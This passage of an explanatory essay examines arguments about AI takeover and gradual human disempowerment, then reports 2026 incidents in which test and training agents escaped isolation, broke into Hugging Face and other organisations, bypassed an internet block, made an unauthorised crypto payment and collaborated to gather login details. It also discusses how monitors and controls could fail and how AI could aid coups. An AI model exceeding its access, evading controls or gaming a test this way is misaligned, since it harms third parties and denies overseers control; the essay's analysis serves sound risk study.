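Carlsmith multiplies his six figures to get his total: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he says his central estimate varies between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. The superforecasters estimated their 1 percent total separately from the steps; multiplying their figures for the steps gives only about 0.2 percent.

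In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares used a shorter, three-step version of the argument and put the risk at 77 percent. He warned that splitting a prediction into many steps tends to make the total probability too low, because people hesitate to give any one step a very high probability and forget how strongly the steps depend on each other. Carlsmith accepts that this bias is possible but replies that a short argument can make it easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong.

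### What the total owes to deployment

Carlsmith defines deployment as the point at which a system leaves the laboratory or test environment and enters "a position of real-world influence", which it may exert through people who follow its instructions. This definition is closer to being put in charge than to public release. A published model that nobody relies on has not been deployed in this sense, but an unreleased model that directs important work inside its developer's offices has, as has a grid model whose suggestions a dispatcher always follows.

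Carlsmith mostly divides the question of whether anyone will deploy a dangerous system between two steps. Step 3 requires that dangerous systems look attractive to deploy, and step 4 covers only the damage done by deployed systems. If both steps were certain, his total would be about 20 percent instead of 5. Barriers to deployment therefore lower his estimate by at most a factor of four, and probably by less, because step 3 also reflects his uncertainty about how hard safe systems will be to build, and step 4 his uncertainty about how much damage unsafe ones would do.

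Carlsmith gives three reasons why sensible people might deploy such a system. First, the system will have proved very useful in testing. Second, competitors will be tempted too, and over time more organisations will be able to build one, so the least careful may determine how soon such systems are deployed. Third, the system may behave well in tests because being deployed would help it reach its objectives. He does not expect anyone to deploy an obviously misbehaving system, and he thinks ordinary testing would reveal many faults.

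Carlsmith's six steps leave out the case that would most directly refute the deployment-gap argument. In what he calls "unintentional deployment", a system gets out of its training environment, or gains influence in some other way, without anyone deciding to deploy it. He would add only a percentage point or two to his total for all the scenarios that don't fit his steps, including this one. When he asked Soares which of those scenarios worried him, Soares mainly named unintentional deployment.

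Deployment is central to the most careful version of the takeover argument. In most of the futures Carlsmith worries about, people choose to give a system some influence, and it then acquires far more than they intended. He could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that there is a gap between building a system and deploying it, but he doubts that people will use that gap well or could always reverse a mistake.

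### Whether people could stop it afterwards

Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives the probability that AI systems seeking power will cause at least a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's estimate is about 14 percent, and the superforecasters' is about 10 percent. These estimates are close, but at step 5 Carlsmith's probability that such a disaster would permanently disempower humanity is eight times theirs.

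Carlsmith gives several reasons for optimism. A trillion dollars in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which falls far short of ending human control. After a disaster on that scale, companies would recall products, legislators would pass laws, and governments might agree on bans that had seemed impossible. People have held back from powerful technologies before. The United States cut back on nuclear power after high-profile accidents, and scientists have not cloned people.

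Carlsmith then explains why warnings might not be enough. A quick repair may remove the behaviour people noticed while leaving its cause in place. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which actions people will detect and correct, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew. And some developers might continue despite knowing the risk. He compares this with climate change, which has kept getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching a consensus in the 1980s.

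Accidents with AI agents could also differ in kind from the accidents in Pinker's statistics. A system seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas a crashed plane does no further damage and nuclear contamination does not resist cleanup. If AI accidents are like this, the falling accident rates of the twentieth century are a poor guide to them.

The superforecasters' figures didn't change Carlsmith's mind much, though he counted them as some evidence against his own view. He says that their written arguments hadn't moved him, that their record on such distant questions is less proven, and that he had already allowed for thoughtful people finding the risk lower than he does. Step 6 also depends heavily on ethics, and a good forecasting record does little to qualify someone to judge ethical questions.

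### AI companies as the first adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor expect years to pass between a new capability and its use for anything important. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that the adopters who matter most in the group's *AI 2027* scenario are the AI companies themselves, followed by politicians, their staff and the military, rather than hospitals and courts.

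AI companies face few of the barriers that slow down a hospital. They know how to use AI, little regulation applies to them, and they can start using a new model as soon as they have it. If each new model speeds up work on the next, they could move through several generations of AI before a typical utility had finished testing one. In a 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project said it expected this loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce systems far beyond human ability.

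The observation about early use is hard to dispute, and it fits the finding by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues that companies alone decide what their internal systems may access. An AI company also has much of what a power-seeking system would need, including money, large computing clusters and the system's own weights. Such a system could gain influence through official channels in very few steps.

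However, quick adoption inside an AI company doesn't give a model control of anything outside it. The AI Futures Project answers that a company with superintelligence could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. It concedes that factories and robots present more barriers, though it doesn't think those barriers would last long. Both answers assume the system is already superhuman. For a reader who doubts that internal use will lead to superintelligence, the argument is a reason to watch AI companies closely but not to expect AI to take control outside them.

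### Where control without alignment would stop working

The AI Futures Project also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can control AI without solving alignment. It agrees that audits, monitoring and limited access are valuable, and in its scenario a mediocre control system gives humanity enough time to survive. But it regards control as "most appropriate to early stages of the AI transition", while systems are close to human level.

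Carlsmith uses the example of a contractor called Bob to show why capability matters. Bob's employer doesn't need him to share their goals. They pay him for his work, keep him away from the company's bank account, and rely on the law to discourage theft. This works because Bob can't get into the account by himself. The same safeguards would not control a more capable Bob. If he were a good enough hacker, he might have access without his employer knowing, and if he were good enough at avoiding detection, the law would not deter him.

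The AI Futures Project likens the difference to the one between defending against ordinary criminals and defending against a national intelligence service. Good passwords deal with most criminals. An agency that expects foreign spies has excellent computer security, but it also checks whether its employees are working for the other side. The AI Futures Project likewise wants developers to make sure that a highly capable system isn't working against them in the first place.

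The comparison shows how a safeguard can fail against a strong opponent, but not which safeguards would fail. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods, such as leaving a machine disconnected or keeping an action physically reversible, don't depend on outwitting the system. It is unclear, though, how long developers would keep such limits on a system that could earn more without them.

### Better defenders, ceilings on ability, and traces

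Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that people with AI tools will become more capable too, so a future AI system would face a society equipped with AI. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He writes that the success of a bid for power depends partly on the strength of its opposition, and that future defenders will have better ways to detect and contain AI systems than people had in 2021. Several misaligned systems might also get in each other's way.

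The AI Futures Project objects that this defence fails if the defenders' own AI is misaligned. In the worst version of its scenario, China and the United States each rely on a misaligned system for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal. The project accepts that defence might be possible if some systems were aligned. So the reply about better tools works only if people have capable systems they can trust, which already requires some success at alignment.

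A second reply is that AI's abilities will hit ceilings, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict for forecasting and persuasion. They think that chance limits everyone's forecasts and that the best humans are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It argues that people around 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but researchers later identified superforecasters, and teams with better methods then did better still. It concedes that forecasting may be near its ceiling and that nobody knows where the ceilings are.

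The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about the slow development of self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so it concludes that development was slow because the cars learned little from each hour on the road, which better AI could change.

Even if AI systems never surpassed the best humans, that would give limited protection. Many copies of one system could work very fast and share what they learn. Fraudsters already talk employees into handing over money and passwords, so a system would not need superhuman persuasion to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would matter more if a takeover required persuading most of a population to give up power.

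A third reply is that a system can't gather much power without leaving traces. Carlsmith lists obstacles that support this. Large scientific or manufacturing projects need buildings, equipment and workers, and a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars. A system trying to improve itself might need as much computing as its developer used to train it. Banks, governments and the owners of large computing clusters watch for unusual activity, and they will probably have better tools by the time APS systems exist.

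Stopping a system requires both detecting what it is doing and being able to shut it down. Carlsmith notes that a laboratory could easily shut down an AI it caught opening a Bitcoin wallet, but a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers could be very hard to remove.

### The abilities the argument needs

The takeover argument requires a system that combines several abilities. The system must carry out long plans and adjust them when they fail. It must understand its own situation well enough to see what more power would do for it. It must be able to get resources nobody assigned to it, by earning them, persuading people or breaking into computers, and to keep them once people want them back. It does not have to be better than people at everything or have a body.

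The evidence for these abilities in 2026 is uneven. The best systems already use other programs to carry out long tasks. They can also break into computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and a break-in is weak evidence that a system could hold on to what it had taken for months while its developer, its victims and the police worked to remove it. Step 5 of Carlsmith's argument depends most on that last ability.

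Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how much the less exotic abilities would help a system take control. Soares thinks high-quality thinking is the main thing a system would need for a decisive advantage, since anyone with an internet connection can already earn money and hire people to do physical work. He expects a sufficiently capable system to invent technologies that nobody could resist. Carlsmith replied that without such inventions or an unlimited ability to hack, it is harder to tell a plausible story in which a system takes over through persuasion, economic productivity or seizing ordinary weapons and infrastructure.

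If Carlsmith is right about that, a system with more ordinary abilities would need a lot of human cooperation, which it might get openly. Carlsmith points out that a power-seeking system could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. If a system gained influence by being useful, people would have no obvious moment to object.

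## The case that people will hand over control step by step

Some researchers expect people to lose control of AI through a long series of ordinary decisions, because a system can gain influence by being useful even if it isn't seeking influence. They accept that people grant AI its authority and may take decades to do so, but they don't think this protects anyone, because each handover makes sense for whoever makes it. A company that refuses to delegate loses business to competitors that do, so the delegation happens anyway.

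### A reviewer who can't keep up

Suppose two firms sell software repairs using the same AI agent, which finishes a repair in 5 minutes. At one firm, an engineer spends 20 minutes reviewing each repair before the customer gets it, and so passes 24 repairs in an eight-hour day. The other firm has dropped review, so its agent completes 96 repairs in the same time, four times as many.

The careful firm could keep up by hiring three more engineers. If each engineer costs $60 an hour, all four cost $1,920 a day, or $20 for each of the 96 repairs. The firm without review can therefore charge up to $20 less per repair and still make as much money. Its customers also wait 5 minutes instead of 25, and the careful firm couldn't remove the extra 20 minutes by hiring more engineers.

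A manager can drop review without being reckless. If review catches a serious mistake in one repair out of 1,000, the careful firm spends $20,000 on wages for each mistake it catches. If such a mistake costs the firm less than that, review loses money.

To remove the advantage of skipping review, the law or an insurer would have to make unreviewed work cost the firm at least $20 more per repair. If the firm were liable for the damage, it would have to pay an average of $20,000 per mistake, or $200,000 if a better agent made only one such mistake in 10,000 repairs. An insurer would have to charge $20 more for each unreviewed repair. If it charged both firms the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive to review. If regulators required review, a firm that ignored them would save about $480,000 over 250 working days. If inspectors caught only one offender in ten each year, the fine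 would have to be at least $4.8 million.

It is reasonable for the required liability to rise as the agent improves, since checking a nearly faultless agent is a poor use of an engineer's time. But liability covers only harm that someone can trace to a firm and put a price on. No court would hold this firm liable for its small part in creating a society where few people understand the software they depend on.

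Competition between countries can also weaken rules of this kind. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. In the example, a foreign firm that pays nothing for skipping review keeps its $20 advantage.

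### Getting what people can measure

Competition explains why people would delegate, but not why the results would be bad. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that they could be bad because machine learning helps much more with goals people can measure quickly than with goals they can't. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was good.

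A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first, this could mean preventing more crime. Christiano expects that it would eventually mean hiding the force's failures and suppressing complaints, because that also improves the figures. He also expects that investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was having the effects they wanted.

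For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the systems became more complex, people would need AI to help with that too, and they would judge that AI by yet another measure. Christiano thinks there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. Some countries might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

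He calls this "going out with a whimper". He also describes a "bang", which resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn but involves many systems. Systems that had learned to seek influence would behave well until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and find that their largely automated forces ignore it.

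Christiano's "whimper" story doesn't depend on AI systems that seek influence. But he offers both of his stories as accounts of what happens if researchers fail to make AI do what its users intend, so they don't show that people would lose control if researchers succeeded.

### Firms that no longer need people

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, focuses on competition between companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities then begin to trade mostly with each other, because they make deals faster than companies run by people. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

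These companies sell excellent goods at very low prices. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against them, since competition cases depend mainly on showing harm to consumers. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

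Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries either loosen their rules too or lose importance. Every version ends the same way because competition drives the process, whichever company takes each step.

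Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person. Likewise, shutting down one company's AI would not stop the companies from automating, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

It is unclear how far the story generalises. Critch notes that competition has sometimes led industries to raise their standards, and that its effects will probably vary by industry. His story also relies partly on misalignment, since the automated companies pursue opaque goals left over from their training. If they did what their shareholders wanted, it is less clear why they would destroy the farmland that feeds those shareholders.

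### What keeps institutions responsive to people

Kulveit and colleagues make the boldest version of the argument, that people could lose control even if each AI system does what its operator asks. They argue that institutions serve people's interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people's work and cooperation. People easily overlook how much this dependence matters, because it has existed in every society so far.

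Employers pay people because they need their work, and companies then compete for the money those people spend. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of the American economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Workers can also strike, and consumers can boycott a company. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and their power to strike, and with less to spend, they would lose much of their influence over what companies produce.

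The early signs could be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI can do only some tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. People might also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, which would make employers more dependent on AI. Even without wages, people could remain well off through investments or government payments but have little say in the economy's direction. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

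Culture has depended on people to spread it. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken as AI writes and recommends more of what people read and keeps them company. A harmful idea could then survive without enough human followers to sustain it. People would have good reasons to let AI take on these roles, since an AI companion can offer more patience and affection than many people get from others.

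Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. People then found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small. Sydney is weak evidence that a culture could spread without people, because people did most of the work of spreading it.

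Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army, staff offices and mostly obey the law without force. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. These needs give people leverage. Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, to show what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they tend to be less responsive to everyone else. If AI companies paid most taxes and AI systems did the work of police and officials, other governments could end up in a similar position. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and even to interpret existing ones.

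The argument about the state has the best evidence of the three, because rentier states exist. But they don't all turn out the same way. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may let people keep some influence after a government stops depending on their taxes.

### How the three reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that stopped serving people could influence the governments that might correct them, as well as the public, whose opinion might correct both. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people would likewise have the money and a motive to win over politicians and the public.

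A remedy for one problem can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government, which no longer needs their taxes. If the government also restricts harmful AI-made media, it gains more control over what voters hear. Giving voters more direct power would let any changes AI had made to culture influence the government more.

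### Why no AI has to rebel

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only systems that do what their owners want more cheaply than people can, whereas the takeover argument requires a system that pursues its own goals despite resistance. In the software example, the manager removes review because it costs too much, without the agent ever trying to escape it.

The argument also doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. One firm might stop reviewing its agent's work when the agent becomes slightly more reliable, a second might do the same when the first cuts its prices, and a third might stop training reviewers because it expects to need fewer of them. Evidence that AI will improve gradually therefore doesn't weaken this argument, though it does count against some takeover scenarios.

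The argument still depends on AI becoming very capable in the end. As long as employers and governments need people for important work, including checking AI, people keep some leverage. If AI stopped improving well short of that point, people might lose influence in some industries but not over society as a whole.

### Can owners and voters reverse a bad delegation?

The most direct objection is that people will still own companies and elect governments. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition gives owners a reason to let AI run their businesses, but not to give the businesses away. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily.

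According to the notes, it is also unclear how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could all lose power. There are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they could ask truthful AI systems where their rivalry was heading. The notes say that if alignment works, it is far more likely that a few people would gain extreme power than that everyone would lose power. Because the process is gradual, people could study the problems as they appeared and respond better than they could today.

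This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is little comfort to anyone who doesn't own much capital or run a government. Owning capital doesn't guarantee keeping power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. In that case, though, power passed to other people rather than to machines.

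Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, has more faith in voters. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he argues that if AI caused most voters economic pain, a democratic government would have to act, especially since American voters' dislike of AI crosses party lines. His argument assumes that democracy survives, and he worries that it might not. Congress and the courts have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to check. Barak also notes that governments responded quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and AI's risks might be gradual and politically contested, like those of climate change.

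Christiano thinks delegation eventually becomes impossible to reverse. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to replace them. Only the second obstacle depends on the AI workers resisting. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, which adds that people who delegate more lose the skills they would need to resist.

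Whether people can reverse a delegation therefore depends largely on when they try. A month after dropping review, the software firm could rehire its engineers. After ten years, the engineers would have found other work, few young people would have learned the job, and customers would rely on 96 repairs a day. A manager who restored review alone would put the firm at a disadvantage. Voters could avoid this by backing a law that required every firm to restore review, since no firm would then fall behind its domestic competitors. But the law would work only if enough people could still do the reviewing.

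One proposed remedy is to give everyone an AI representative that faithfully pursues their interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that this would help somewhat, but points out that companies and states pursue goals too. A large company could also afford more and better AI than most of the people dealing with it.

According to the notes, handing decisions to AI may not be bad, because people are often selfish and make mistakes, and a well-aligned AI might serve their interests better than they could. This is a disagreement about values. Someone who cares mainly about results might welcome the handover, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves would consider it a loss even if it went well.

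### Can people move from doing the work to supervising it?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control by supervising AI, without approving everything it does. The software firm could have its one engineer review a quarter of the agent's 96 repairs, which would cut the cost of review from $20 to $5 per repair. If a simple program could pick out the riskiest quarter, the engineer might still catch most serious mistakes.

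The arrangement becomes harder to maintain as the agent speeds up. If it finished a repair in one minute, it would complete 480 a day, and the same engineer could check only 5 percent of them. The program that chose which repairs to check would then have more influence over safety than the engineer. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work in general to become too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee closely.

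AI could do more of the checking. Barak thinks AI systems make good monitors because they can read any number of documents and because people can erase their memories, which makes it safer to show them secrets. He argues that current models fail by misunderstanding a task or pursuing it in the wrong way, rather than by secretly working towards an unrelated goal, so one model can watch another without the two conspiring. Christiano had warned that monitors trained in the same way as the systems they watch might also learn to seek influence.

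Even honest monitors would not resolve the concern that Kulveit and colleagues raise. A monitor can report that an agent broke a rule, but in their scenario the agents may not break any. People would also have to track how much influence they were losing, so the paper proposes measuring, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

### Does earlier automation show that people stay in charge?

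Machines have taken over work for more than two centuries, and people still run companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may differ from earlier machines, which either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the more complex work to people. A calculator does sums, but someone still has to know which sums to do, while AI may eventually be able to do both.

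This reply relies on a prediction about what AI will be able to do, so the history of automation can't refute it. But the prediction isn't yet true of AI in general, and in each earlier wave of automation, people found new work that machines couldn't do. That history is a good reason to expect people to keep important roles while AI has serious gaps in its abilities. It is much less reassuring if those gaps close, because people's past leverage came from work that only they could do.

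## Whether harm can come before release: the incidents of 2026

The takeover and handover arguments mostly concern AI systems that nobody has built yet. But AI companies reported a series of accidents in 2026 with models they were still training or testing, so people can already check the claim that a model harms nobody before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that such harm was possible.

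### Theft, insiders and unintended goals

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, objects to AI companies concentrating their safety checks just before release. Such checks suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it, and METR says this could happen before release if outsiders steal the model, employees misuse it, or the model pursues goals nobody intended.

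A company can end the risk from public use by withdrawing a model, and the risk from internal use by no longer running it. But the risk of theft remains as long as the company keeps the weights, and a thief could bypass all the developer's checks.

OpenAI employees warned executives and the board that too many people could read internal documents, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which relays a Reuters investigation. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems, and that the shared code repository its staff worried about doesn't contain its models' weights. None of the accidents described below involved stolen weights.

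METR's second route, misuse by insiders, could in the extreme case lead to a seizure of power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A leader could staff an army or a government with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people rely on. Or a few officials in an AI company or a government could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to gain enough power to stage a coup. Forethought's summary of the work, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try, and warns that a coup could happen even in established democracies.

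The first two dangers fit the view that harm comes with deployment, because the loyal systems must first be deployed in the army or the government. But exclusive access exists only while other people lack the system, so keeping a model unreleased could make this danger worse. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI companies to share their most capable systems with several outside parties. They also want companies to enforce rules against misuse and check systems for secret loyalties.

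So far the public evidence of misuse by insiders is slight. Mediafax reports that the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026. He is accused in court documents of planting a recording device in an executive conference room and using an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel. The accusations are unproven, and he might have found the travel information without AI.

METR's third route to harm is a model pursuing unintended goals. METR feared that AI agents inside a company might sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters, and that some of this could happen even during training. The accidents of 2026 mostly involved this route, although the agents' goals were much more ordinary.

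### What happened in 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. A research model OpenAI had kept for internal use did most of this, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two as unreleased.

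OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. An outside firm had supplied the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models had internet access, although their instructions said they did not.

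An earlier case, from June, came to light in September. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. It is unclear whether OpenAI was training or testing the model at the time, because BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* describes it both ways.

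The last case happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

| Case | Step reached | Connected? | Authority over what it touched? | Reported damage | Response |
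|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Testing; the main model was for internal use only | Yes, to tools and an internal service with internet access; OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline | None | The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and login details | OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights, delayed training, and strengthened isolation and monitoring |
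| Claude models and three organisations, from April | Testing; unclear whether customers could already use two of the three models | Yes, to the internet, by mistake | None over the real systems; the task was to attack a fictional target | One model reached several hundred rows of a company's data; another's harmful code ran on 15 outside systems | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and began notifying the organisations |
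| Medicare statistics website, June | Unclear: training or testing | Yes, to live websites | None over the non-public files | The agent read non-public files; OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records | OpenAI notified Australia in September; the government set up a taskforce |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Training | Yes, to tools; OpenAI meant to keep the agent off the live internet | None beyond any member of the public's | None reported | Staff stopped the run; OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused work on its most capable models |

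The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted training. Other companies may have had similar accidents. BOL News mentions concerns raised by tests of Google's models, and an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. But neither report describes a case at another company in enough detail to add it to the table.

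### How much remains unknown

Most of these accounts come from the companies responsible. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack independently. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May, weeks earlier, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them.

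Victims often didn't notice either. Hugging Face did detect the attack and made it public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not known Claude had been in their systems. In Australia, almost twelve weeks passed before OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the Medicare website, and the agency took another day and a half to see the message. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

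The table therefore covers only part of what happened. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents by mid-October. Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI learned of them months later. In one, a model under test made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unintended activity by its agents.

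California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these cases public. Not all of the cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem the whole industry shares.

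It is also hard to say how often a model behaves this way. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that six had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should still expect several break-ins. The rate also depends on the tests. Anthropic's models were told to hack something, whereas the agent that got into the Medicare website was only supposed to do research.

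### The cases against each meaning of "deployed"

The Hugging Face attack shows that a model can do harm without being deployed, if "deployed" means released. The model mainly responsible was never meant for the public. The damage was modest, but another company lost private data and control of some of its servers.

These models were probably more dangerous before release than they would have been afterwards, because companies add many of their safeguards to the released product. OpenAI repeated the test with the software and standing instructions from ChatGPT, and found that its models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall by more than a factor of 100. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies had left these safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them.

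If "deployed" means connected to the outside world, the claim is consistent with these incidents, because every model in the table was running with tools and had some route out. But in three of the four cases, the developer thought it had closed that route. OpenAI's safety case for the September training run, its argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. A company can't guard a connection it doesn't know about, so this version of the claim is less reassuring than it seems.

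The cases also refute the claim if "deployed" means put in charge, since nobody had given the models authority over the systems they entered. The cryptocurrency payment is an especially clear example, because the model spent money from a wallet its testers had not given it.

A defender of the claim could reply that the companies had delegated some control, because they let agents work for long periods with little human review, and OpenAI's usual monitors were not running on the July tests. But if leaving an agent unwatched counts as putting it in charge, then delegation can happen as early as training, and it is no longer a late step at which people get a last chance to refuse.

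A handful of break-ins with limited damage leaves the weaker claim, that most harm comes through deployment, untouched.

### Harm that came before anyone granted authority

The incidents give the most support to the worry that an AI system could take access nobody gave it. That worry had been largely theoretical, and it contradicts premise 3 of the deployment-gap argument, that only people grant access and authority. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that the company had tested and believed secure. They then entered the systems of a second company, which had no part in the decision to run the test.

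The agents also showed a limited form of instrumental convergence. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in the July tests separate, but it found that they began working together. Some stopped pursuing their own tasks and started collecting access, information and login details that might help the group. Nobody had trained or told them to seek power over Hugging Face. They were trying to pass a hard test, and for 198 of its 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever found a correct answer.

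Still, what happened falls far short of what the takeover argument describes. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in, and others argued over what was acceptable. Anthropic says that none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere, and OpenAI's account describes no such attempt. OpenAI's agents gained nothing on the test by breaking into Hugging Face, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it.

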